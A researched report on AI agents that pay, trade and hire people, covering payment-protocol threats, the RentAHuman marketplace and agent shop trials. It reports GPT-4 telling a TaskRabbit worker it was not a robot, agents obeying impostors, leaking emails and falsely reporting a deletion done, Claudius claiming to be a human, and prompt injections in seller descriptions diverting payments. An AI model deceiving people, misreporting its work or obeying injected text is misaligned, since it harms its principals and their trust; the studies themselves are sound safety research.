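*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) examines a weakness in version 0.2 of AP2. Signatures protect an order from changes after signing, but AP2 does not protect the product pages, messages from other agents and results from software tools that the agent uses to choose the order. For example, if a seller's product page falsely states that a cartridge fits every printer, a purchasing agent could rely on that claim and place an order that meets all the firm's conditions and carries valid signatures.

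Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high in at least one type of system. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. Misleading the agent before it signs scores 7.2 out of 10. This score is the average of a conventional severity rating of 8.3 and a rating of 6.5 for features of agents, such as autonomy, reduced by 3%. The scores help rank the threats, but they don't measure how often such attacks would succeed against a real shop.

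Some risks depend on how companies set up the system. On a marketplace, a user may sign a mandate that names only the marketplace, even though the goods come from a seller the user never sees. If the buyer's and seller's agents get information from the same tool server, whoever controls that server can mislead both.

Signatures can also be valid when the agent has made an honest mistake. Wagman gives the example of an agent that has $5,000 to plan a family holiday and books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. The user authorised the spending and the airline delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman wants mandates to include priorities and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." Software can enforce that condition if the airline labels its fares correctly, but "a hotel the children will like" would be much harder to enforce.

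### Using a mandate twice

A mandate can also do harm after it is signed, if somebody uses it more than once or for the wrong purchase. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, identifies two such weaknesses in the early version of AP2.

In a replay, the same valid mandate is used to pay twice. This can happen without any theft if an agent loses its connection and retries. The protocol gave mandates an expiry time but did not require the party checking them to record which ones it had already accepted.

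The other weakness is a failure of context binding, where a mandate meant for one shop or task works for another. The signature is still valid because the mandate is unchanged, but the system has not checked that the mandate is being used for the intended shop or task.

Lan and colleagues propose a checkpoint that every payment request must pass before it reaches a shop or payment company. It compares the task, agent, shop and permitted action with those in the signed mandate. It also rejects any request that reuses the mandate's single-use number. It checks and records the number in one step, so two simultaneous requests with the same number can't both get through.

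In a simulation, checking only signatures and expiry times stopped none of the attacks. Allowing each mandate to be used only once stopped repeated payments to the same shop but not mandates redirected elsewhere, and context checks did the reverse. Using both stopped every attack tested and added about 3.8 milliseconds to each request at 10,000 requests a second.

The attacks broke exactly the rules that the checkpoint enforces, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Lan and colleagues also used a simulated shop and assumed that nobody could compromise the checkpoint. Their results still show that a payment system needs both checks. They acknowledge that neither check helps if an agent has been misled into obtaining a valid mandate for a bad purchase.

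Version 0.2 of AP2, released two months later, included defences against replay. One rule bars an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. But AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, so a shop shouldn't rely on the agent to follow that rule. Aviv and colleagues say the parties checking a closed mandate should ensure it works only once. They rate replay as a medium threat before any added defences, and slightly worse when several agents can use the same authorisation at once.

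### When one agent pays another

The purchasing agent might pay a research agent $20 to compare toner suppliers. If it pays first, the research agent may deliver nothing, and if the research agent delivers first, the firm may refuse to pay. Zhang and colleagues call this gap "payment-service decoupling", because the blockchain can show that $20 moved but not whether anyone did the work.

Escrow can reduce the risk. The purchasing agent puts $20 into a smart contract, and the research agent can check that the money is there before starting. The contract pays the research agent when the buyer accepts the work, or refunds the buyer if nothing arrives by a deadline. Somebody also has to decide what happens if the work arrives and the buyer rejects it.

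For some purchases, software can confirm delivery. If a seller publishes the hash of a data file before the sale, the buyer can check that it received exactly that file, though a matching hash doesn't show that the data are accurate. A courier's scan can show that a box reached the office but not that it contains the toner the agent ordered.

Quality is harder to judge because each possible reviewer has a weakness. The purchasing agent could reject good work to save $20, and the research agent would presumably approve its own. An independent agent could compare the report with the original request, but text hidden in the report might mislead it. A human could check the suppliers' prices, but an hour of their time would cost more than the report.

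Objective tests work better where they exist. The firm could agree to pay only if the report names five suppliers and each price matches the supplier's website. The agents could also split the job, with $4 due after each supplier, so neither side risks more than $4 at a time.

When a service charges by use, the buyer may be unable to see how much work the seller did. An agent that sells answers from a language model might bill for a long calculation after performing a short one. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* argues that this problem affects any protocol that charges for hidden computation, and estimates the room for manipulation at 35 to 3,213 times across ten commercial models. A fixed price per answer removes the incentive to exaggerate the work, but the seller may then do as little as possible.

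### Mastercard's pilot

In June 2026, Mastercard announced Agent Pay for Machines, a service for small automatic payments. It gives each agent an identity, enforces the owner's permissions and limits, and settles payments by card, bank account or stablecoin, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard launches Agent Pay for Machines*.

In October, Mastercard demonstrated the service at a conference held by the internet company Cloudflare. The marketing agency Hype gave an agent a budget and a sample assignment, a campaign for a new protein bar. The agent bought social media research from a company called AIsa and eight advertising images through Cloudflare. It made nine payments without opening a customer account with either seller, and stayed within its budget.

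The agent used x402, but its payments did not go to the blockchain one by one. When a seller asked for money, the agent signed a voucher that was valid only within its approved limits. The seller checked the voucher and delivered at once. etailment's *Mastercard* (2026) explains that sellers can collect these vouchers and redeem them together later, which makes very small sales worthwhile.

A seller who delivers before the money arrives normally risks not being paid if the buyer lacks the funds. Mastercard promises "guaranteed settlement", so a seller could rely on Mastercard instead of a stranger's wallet. Card networks already play a similar role, but relying on one gives up some of the independence from financial companies that stablecoins offer. Coinbase supplied the wallet technology, and BVNK, which Mastercard had bought in August, acted as the agent's wallet.

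Nine payments to two chosen partners show that the parts can work together, but don't test how the service handles a dishonest seller, a stolen key or a disagreement about an image. The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) reports that developers can now try the service, but that Mastercard has not yet released it commercially.

### How much money agents really move

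One public dashboard showed about 130 million x402 payments by May 2026, but that count may include wash trading, in which the same party pays itself to create the appearance of business. Wash trading costs very little on x402 because the facilitator pays the network fee and the money comes back to the payer.

Ling and colleagues tried to separate real demand from such activity in 280 days of payments on Base, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. Payments on the blockchain aren't labelled as x402, as Xiong and colleagues also note, so Ling's team counted USDC transfers of the right type that a known x402 facilitator had submitted. They then traced where each payer's money came from and where each recipient's money went.

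| What the figure includes | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All USDC transfers of the type x402 uses | 140.3 million | $772.1 million |
| Those submitted by known x402 facilitators | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Those left after removing provably fictitious payments | About 107.7 million | $20.3 million |
| Those shown to reach a service in Coinbase's catalogue | — | $187,861 |

The measured value of x402 payments depends heavily on which transfers are counted. Requiring a known facilitator removed less than 3% of the transfers but 94% of the value.

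Ling and colleagues classified 21.2% of the x402 payments as fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 63.8% moved within a group of linked wallets, such as wallets first funded by the same source. Some of these payments may be legitimate, such as a wallet company moving money between its customers' agents, but they aren't evidence of demand from independent buyers. The remaining 15% went to recipients outside any group the payer was known to belong to.

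Genuine independent spending is therefore between $187,861 and $20.3 million, or roughly $670 to $72,000 a day. The upper figure is high because it still includes payments within linked groups, while the lower one omits sales by any real sellers the researchers could not identify. Both may include purchases not made by AI agents, since an ordinary program can send the same request.

A smaller measurement also suggests modest use. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) followed a single x402 contract on Base, which handled $108,700 in December 2025 and $326 in March 2026. The paper calls the economic activity "negligible", but one contract can't show how much x402 is used overall, or whether its total use collapsed between those months.

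Coinbase's catalogue gives a better idea of what sellers earn. In June 2026 it listed 25,163 services that accepted payment on Base, but these used only 811 payment addresses. Of those addresses, 624 had ever received a payment, which may have been just the owner testing the service. The median lifetime total among the 624 was $3.96, and only 249 had received $10 or more.

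## Agents that hire people

An agent that can pay for data can also pay a person. Suppose the purchasing agent finds a toner shop with unusually low prices and needs to check that the shop exists. It could offer $20 to someone nearby for a photograph of the shopfront. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani opened RentAHuman, a marketplace for such bounties, on 1 February 2026.

A language model had already recruited a person three years earlier, in a safety test that OpenAI reported in March 2023. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it was not and that poor eyesight made the images hard to see. The worker then solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the browser on the model's instructions, so the test is better evidence that a model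 could deceive a worker than that it could hire one by itself.

### One hire, step by step

The technology writer Brooke Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, describes a hire in which software makes every decision on the client's side, but RentAHuman says the client can choose a worker or leave the choice to an agent. In the shopfront job, either a person or an agent could make the client's decision at each step.

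| Step | What the agent can do | Where a person may be deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write the instructions, the pay and the proof it wants | The office manager may have written the listing |
| Match | Search profiles by skill, place and price and message someone, or post a bounty and pick an applicant | The manager may pick; the worker decides whether to accept |
| Escrow | Commit the money before the work starts | The manager may have to approve the payment |
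| Proof | Receive the photograph | The worker decides what to photograph and send |
| Acceptance | Compare the photograph with the instructions | The manager may look at it herself |
| Payment | Tell the platform to release the money | The manager may confirm; the platform's staff may step in if the payment fails |

Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* reports that the platform adds an 18% fee to the client's bill, so the $20 photograph would cost the firm $23.60.

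A listing looks much the same to a worker whether a person or an agent wrote it, and heise online's *Rent a human* reports that people write some of them. The best-known agent on RentAHuman, a bot called Memeothy, may also have had a person behind it. Memeothy had reportedly hired several people. The German newspaper Die Zeit spoke to three of them, according to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026). All three had approached the bot themselves, and the deals had taken place in messages on X. When Die Zeit wrote to Memeothy through RentAHuman, the reply took more than a week. That is slow for software and may mean a person was answering, but Artificial Studio sells AI tools and gives this account second-hand.

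### Sign-ups and finished jobs

Most of the large numbers reported about RentAHuman come from counters on its own website. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* and Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* recorded them in the site's first days, and *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) recorded them later that month.

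| Date in 2026 | Registered workers | Agents, bounties and finished jobs | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 81,000+ | About 80 agents | The News International |
| Early February | 164,457 | 81 agents; 11,009 "bounties" | Financial Express |
| 20 February | 539,000 | 303 public listings; 12,049 "bounties" | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| 11 March | 590,000+ | 11,300 "bounties"; 5,500 finished jobs, according to Tani | Becher |
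| 3 December | 787,000+ | No count of finished jobs | RentAHuman |

The bounty counter probably counts places for workers, not listings. One listing can offer hundreds of places, and the 303 listings on 20 February offered 12,049 in total, exactly the number on the homepage. So there were even fewer separate tasks to apply for than the counter showed.

The worker counter is no more reliable. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that the site claimed more than 70,000 registrations when researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. In February, Christopher Helm, a business informatics researcher, found the platform's database unprotected and downloaded it. According to Artificial Studio's account of Die Zeit's investigation, more than 400,000 of its 500,000 profiles were duplicates, which leaves at most about 100,000. PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails*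 describes a leak of 187,714 addresses in March. These two totals don't match, but both are far below the number the site displayed.

Helm also found that every profile showed zero "Total Bookings", which seems to contradict the 5,500 finished jobs Tani reported a few weeks later. The column may have left out bounties, which the platform handles separately from direct bookings, and that could explain part of the gap. But Mehta and Deshkumar found only 37 bounties marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no worker as hired. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed Tani's figure.

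Journalists who tried to get work were no more successful. Futurism's *Boss Moves* reports that the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself at $20 an hour and then at $5, but no agent contacted him. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, and got no reply. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He earned nothing, according to his own account, republished by Ars Technica as *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). A second reporter applied for a job describing the taste of cheese and had not been hired when Hindustan Times' *I applied to work for an AI* appeared.

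These trials suggest that the number of registrations is a poor measure of how much work is available on the site. All of them date from the first weeks, so they can't show how much work it offers now.

### What 303 bounties contain

Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every bounty that RentAHuman displayed publicly on the afternoon of 20 February. The sample excludes hidden and deleted bounties, and 57% of it comes from launch week. The prefix of each poster's ID shows how the poster connected. People or programs using the website posted 204 of the bounties. The other 99 (32.7%) came through API keys (52) or MCP (47).

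These 99 bounties came through channels built for software, but autonomous agents didn't necessarily decide to post them. A person can write a short script that posts ten listings, or dictate a listing to a chatbot. An agent that operates a browser, however, counts as a website user. The 32.7% is therefore a minimum for automated posting, as Mehta and Deshkumar say, but it could overstate or understate the share posted by agents acting by themselves.

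Some listings showed other possible signs of automation. One MCP account posted 20 bounties with a median gap of 28 seconds, and many listings reused the same text, but a script could do both without an AI agent. A few listings gave 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, as the place to send results, so the results would never have left the worker's machine. This suggests that a program wrote those listings and nobody checked them. Another account offered $90 for a 3D modeller to design a robot shell, explaining "I need a body," but the account's owner could have asked for that as a joke.

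Mehta and Deshkumar each labelled all 303 bounties as abusive or not, without seeing the other's labels, and disagreed on 24. They report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels that match and *p*ₑ is the share expected to match by chance. The published κ is 0.86. But 24 disagreements make *p*ₒ about 0.92, and if each coder flagged around 17% of the bounties, *p*ₑ is 0.72 and κ is about 0.72, which is still good agreement. The paper then sorts the abusive bounties into six classes.

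| Class | Bounties | Median offer | What the worker would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Open accounts for somebody else to use |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Pose as another person at work or in interviews |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Gather facts about a place, organisation or person |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow or comment for pay |
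| Help with one-time codes | 1 | $60 | Help someone get past a login check |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join financial sites through someone's referral link |

The often-quoted median of $25 per worker covers all the bounties except two joke offers. Four of the six abusive classes paid less than that.

"Abusive" is a broad label. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance bounties asked workers to phone an organisation such as a public library and confirm its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar also flagged an order for a cold drink in Barcelona at half past seven. Another bounty asked someone to find and approach a named person in San Francisco, which is much more worrying.

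Mehta and Deshkumar then tested seven simple filters, which looked for signs such as requests to open accounts, contact outside the platform, or many places at low pay. The filters flagged 52 bounties, 51 of them abusive. This is close to a best case, because the researchers wrote the filters after reading the same bounties, didn't test them on new listings, and added two borderline cases to the abusive group after the filters had caught them. They also don't explain why they count 51 abusive bounties here but only 35 in the six classes.

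Depending on which total is right, between 12% and 17% of the bounties were abusive. Mehta and Deshkumar's study establishes that people were openly offering money for such jobs on a site built for agents, and that hundreds of workers applied. They cite earlier research that put the abusive share at about 30% on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site, so their study doesn't show that hiring through agents attracts more abuse than hiring through people. It also doesn't show how many of the abusive jobs anyone carried out.

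### Harmless pieces of a harmful plan

Filters and workers read one listing at a time, so they can miss a harmful purpose split across several tasks. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer's article in JURIST, gives the hypothetical example of a client who wants to know someone's daily routine. The client's agent pays one worker to note when a person leaves a building, another to photograph an address, and a third to see which car is outside a house at night. Each errand could have an innocent purpose, and only the agent and its client see the combined results.

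Sometimes the client might not know the plan either. An agent with a broad goal, such as "find out everything about this supplier", could come up with errands that the client never read and would have refused to allow. In that case, no person may know the plan, unlike when a malicious client is behind it.

Neither JURIST nor Mehta and Deshkumar document a real case of a plan divided in this way. People could divide a plan like this before agents existed, by posting several jobs on a freelance site. But they had to write the listings, answer the applicants and combine the results themselves, while an agent can do this work for hundreds of workers at very little cost.

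The platform could check who is paying for each task and disclose the name if a court asks, much like the licence-plate identifiers that Hadfield and colleagues propose. This would give investigators an initial lead. But a criminal could still use a front company or a stolen card, and workers couldn't learn what a task is for from the payer's name.

**Screening.** Filters and human reviewers can catch a listing that asks for something plainly illegal, but they can't do much about "photograph this shopfront", because a purchasing agent with an honest purpose and a burglar would word the request the same way. Rejecting all such listings would make the platform useless for the jobs it does best.

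**Telling workers that the client is an agent.** In RentAHuman's data, 300 of the 303 posters had the label "human", including all 99 that used the software channels. Mehta and Deshkumar want listings to label posters accurately and show which channel they used. An accurate label would have given an honest answer to the TaskRabbit worker who asked whether the client was a robot. But a client can avoid the label by posting through the website, and if nearly every listing has a label, workers will learn to ignore it.

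Workers could have the right to refuse a job on arrival without losing their rating or the pay for their journey. This only helps if they can see the danger, and with about fifty registered workers for every place, someone else will probably take a job that one worker refuses.

**Records across tasks.** The platform could link every task from the same payer and look for a name or address that keeps coming up. Unlike the other remedies, this one could reveal the plan itself. An agent could avoid detection by using several accounts or marketplaces, so the marketplaces would have to share their records. The result would be a large database of workers' movements and of the people they had been sent to look at. RentAHuman has exposed its users' email addresses once, which is a strong reason not to trust it with such a database.

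Naming the payer and linking records work only in combination. Without a verified payer, the platform can't tell that ten accounts belong to one client. Even with both, someone has to review the patterns the system flags.

### Who the worker is working for

The purchasing agent can't employ the worker who photographs the shopfront, because the law doesn't treat an agent as a person. The possible employers are the firm, the IT contractor that runs the agent, and the platform. According to Clubic, RentAHuman's terms make the client responsible for what its agent does and for paying the people it hires. The platform calls itself an intermediary. If the contractor opened the account in its own name, the worker might have to claim the $20 from the contractor, who could then try to recover it from the firm.

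Older platforms have similar terms. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* describes workers as independent contractors, not employees of Amazon or of the people who post tasks. Courts can disregard such wording if the facts contradict it. As JURIST notes, the UK Supreme Court decided in 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers" with a right to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their fares and routes, but an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026.

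JURIST expects agents to strengthen workers' claims to be employees, because agents give very exact instructions and close control is a sign of employment. That seems right for someone who follows an agent's orders all day for months. But a person who sets their own price, takes one photograph and never hears from the firm again looks much more like a contractor.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier for platform workers to prove that they are employees. If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that the platform is the employer unless the platform proves otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a worker generally can't enforce the directive against a private company and has to rely on older national rules.

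RentAHuman fits the directive awkwardly because the presumption concerns control by the platform. If the platform only lists workers and holds the money, while the firm's agent gives the instructions and judges the photograph, the firm has most of the control. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, but that rule binds platforms, so it would not stop a client's agent from rejecting a good photograph.

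### Pay, injury, tax and discrimination

Even when the money is in escrow, the worker may not get it. In the bounty study, Mehta and Deshkumar report that one of them applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot. The client never accepted the application or paid. They suspect that clients collect free work this way, and want the platform to make clients either pay or formally reject what they receive. Other marketplaces give workers even less recourse. Under AI Agent Store's *Terms of Service*, a smart contract decides payment disputes on its Claw Earn marketplace, and the company says it can't reverse the outcome. In the United States, an employee can take a claim for unpaid wages to a labour agency, but a contractor has to sue for breach of contract, which hardly anyone will do for $20.

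Injuries can cost far more. US employers generally have to carry workers' compensation insurance, which pays injured employees regardless of fault. A contractor who falls on the way to the toner shop usually has to pay their own bills or prove that somebody was negligent. Financial Express found no mention of insurance on RentAHuman's site in February, and the terms Clubic read leave it to the participants.

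Those terms also leave tax to the participants. American workers owe tax on this income whether or not anybody reports it. Since January 2026, US businesses have had to report payments to a contractor only if they total at least $2,000 in a year. Payment platforms generally report only when a worker receives more than $20,000 across more than 200 transactions, so few people doing $20 errands will receive a form. A firm whose agent hires the same person every week could pass $2,000 without noticing, and would then need the worker's name and taxpayer number, which the agent may never have asked for.

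An agent that picks from a list of profiles can also discriminate. According to JURIST, Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool trained on ten years of its own hiring records because the tool had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". The main US law against discrimination at work protects employees, not contractors, and exempts firms with fewer than fifteen employees. Section 1981, an older civil rights law, bans racial discrimination in contracts of all kinds but doesn't cover sex or age. A woman might therefore have no federal claim if the purchasing agent passed her over for a bounty because of her sex.

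Some people cannot join RentAHuman because of where they live. The JURIST commentary reports that its author tried to join from Iran and was told that bounties were not available there. US sanctions restrict many payments to Iran, but the commentary argues that blanket filters by country block far more than the law requires.

### Whether such work is worth having

The JURIST article does not call for shutting these marketplaces down, and it accepts that the demand is real. For $23.60 the small firm can check a supplier in a city where it has no staff. The worker gets a short paid job without an interview, and could fit it around other work. RentAHuman's page in Y Combinator's start-up directory presents agents as a source of new jobs in the physical economy. Tani has said that people would love to have a bot as their boss because it won't shout or play office politics, but Rogers received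 ten messages from Adi in one day and might disagree.

Workers benefit only if there are enough jobs, and so far workers have been easier to find than jobs. RentAHuman charges them $9.99 a month for a verified profile with priority in the listings, and says on its Y Combinator page that it reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch. About 2,000 subscriptions would bring in that much even if no jobs were completed. According to Artificial Studio, Helm contacted hundreds of users, including some who had paid for verification, and none had ever received work.

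An older objection is to renting people at all. JURIST quotes an American labour newspaper from 1848, which held that a worker who sells his labour sells himself. Taken literally, this objection would condemn most jobs, including those with a human boss. It is stronger against a marketplace that offers to "give your AI a body", because the worker may be unable to find out who wants the errand done or why. Better pay would not solve that problem, but clients could partly solve it by giving their names and reasons.

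## What agents have done with accounts and money

Nobody outside RentAHuman can tell how often an agent, rather than a person, decided to hire somebody there. Researchers who set up their own agents and keep the logs can say much more about who did what. Most of their trials have involved little or no money, but they show how agents behave with a mailbox, a shop or a payment card.

### Six agents with email accounts

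For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six AI agents using the OpenClaw program. Each agent had an owner, its own email account, 20 gigabytes of storage and access to shared Discord chats. The agents ran day and night on separate virtual machines, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions, but they had no money. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

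The agents often obeyed people who weren't their owners. One researcher told an agent called Ash that he urgently needed to find a lost message, and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subjects. When he asked for the contents, it sent the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him.

Another researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris. In a chat where Ash had already refused this person's requests, it detected that the user ID had not changed and refused again. In a new private chat, Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the display name as proof of identity. It then deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and let the impostor give someone else administrative control.

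An agent called Jarvis refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails. When asked for the full emails instead, it sent them with that number and a bank account number unredacted. A purchasing agent that behaved like this might refuse to reveal a supplier's bank details and then forward an invoice containing them.

Some agents also reported work they hadn't done. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its mail program instead. She approved, and Ash reset the program and reported success. But the email was still in the online mailbox, and Chris had to set up Ash's email again. So if the purchasing agent reports that it has cancelled an order, the office manager should check with the shop.

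Other failures wasted resources. Two agents told to reply to each other kept going for about an hour, and a request to watch a file left two programs running with no instruction to stop. Ten emails with large attachments put a mail server out of action.

In other tests the agents behaved well. One recognised more than 14 variations of an attack that used fake system messages and hidden instructions. Ash refused to forge an email's sender, even when the researcher presented this as a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had leaked the bank account number, refused to change that number in the stored emails, although it had access to the files.

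The agents Doug and Mira rejected a message from someone claiming to be their owner, who said an impostor had taken over his accounts. They were right to reject it, but they checked by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen, and a thief in control of it would have given the same answer. Doug also warned Mira that one researcher kept making suspicious requests. Mira promised to stop complying, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new rule in Mira's files.

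The study was designed to find out whether such failures could happen, so it can't show how common they are. Its setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice to keep strangers away from an agent's chats. The worst leaks came from agents running Kimi K2.5, but the researchers did not run the same tests on both models. People started most of the agents' actions, and creating the email accounts took a lot of human help, so the agents were less independent than their access suggests.

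### Shops run by agents

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, have given agents more responsibility for money. Project Vend began in 2025 with a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models and better tools in the same shop. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real store in the city, Andon Market, managed by an agent called Luna.

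| Trial | Model and date | What the agent controlled | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7, about a month in spring 2025 | Choice of stock, prices and discounts | Supplied the goods and stocked the shelves |
| Project Vend, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5; reported in December 2025 | The same, plus links for collecting payments | Approved every purchase, delivered goods, stopped bad deals |
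| Andon Market | Claude models, from April 2026 | A $100,000 budget, a payment card, bookkeeping, stock, prices, hiring and shifts | Handled permits, employed the staff legally, read its messages to them |

In phase one, the shop lost money. A customer offered the agent running it, nicknamed Claudius, $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount although they were almost its only customers. When somebody pointed this out, it agreed to stop, but it was offering discounts again within days. Around 1 April it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand.

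In phase two, the shop rarely had a loss-making week by the end of 2025. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, look up prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Its quotes became higher and its delivery dates later, but both were more realistic. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from this requirement, because the models and tools also changed and staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

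Adding a second agent as a manager, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash that had to approve financial decisions, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but Cash approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop as much as giving the goods away. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

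People also had to stop some deals. Both agents were ready to fix a price for a January delivery of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius, which had no authority to hire, tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. *The Wall Street Journal* then tested the system in its newsroom, where reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

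**Andon Market.** Luna can pay suppliers itself, unlike Claudius in phase two. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that in the store's second week Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely. The founders were right, and after about five months just over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The store had taken in around $20,000 and spent about the same on the AI model alone. A month earlier, Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* had reported that the store was "down $62,000", but that may be a misreading of the amount left.

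The real loss is probably larger than the fall in the budget. If the $20,000 in sales went into the same account, Luna had spent about $60,000. Entrepreneur gives the rent as $7,500 a month, so five months' rent and the AI bill come to

5 × $7,500 + $20,000 = $57,500

That leaves about $2,500 for stock and three employees' wages, which can't be enough, so Andon Labs is presumably paying some of the costs from other funds.

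Some of the poor results come from ordinary bad decisions. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. When an employee asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it through Venmo, where it had no account. It also posted an employee's salary in a chat that other staff could read.

Luna wrote an attendance rule but lost track of it, and one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its policies and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (The Free Press Journal, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). The headlines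 about an AI firing a worker leave out these human steps.

In the spring, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the first two weeks, too short a period to judge a business. In its first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. It later bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put these orders on display as a "Hall of Shame". Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the orders.

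A spending limit would have allowed the egg order because the eggs were cheap, so catching the mistake depended on somebody knowing about the stove. Comparing the trials doesn't show whether newer models are better at running shops, because Andon Market pays rent and has to attract strangers, while Claudius sold snacks from a fridge to its maker's staff.

### Markets where agents deal with each other

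In these shops the customers and employees were people. Two experiments put agents on both sides of a sale.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The customers wanted a meal or a building contractor. Their agents could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay, but the people, businesses and money were all invented. The researchers measured each customer's benefit as

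*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price paid and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. *V*, the value of having the need met, was twice the average price of the requested items. If a meal costs $12 on average, an agent that finds the right one for $10 earns its customer $24 − $10 = $14. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating the customer asked for, the customer is $10 worse off.

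When given the three best matches, agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they were shown.

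With every model, agents also accepted the first offer they received most of the time (60% to 100%) and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, though the smallest, when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, was 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%). A toner shop would gain more there from replying quickly than from cutting its prices. The firm could counter this by requiring its purchasing agent to collect three quotes before it pays.

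The researchers then let some businesses cheat, with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injections in their descriptions. Prompt injection often diverted every payment to the cheating business when the customer's agent used GPT-4o or one of two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. But Anthropic's staff could still talk Claudius, which ran on Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, into bad deals. A person in a chat can keep trying until something works, which a business can't do with a single false description.

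In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real goods on behalf of employees. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received $100 to spend. Their agents then bargained for a week without consulting them. In the run whose deals were honoured, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

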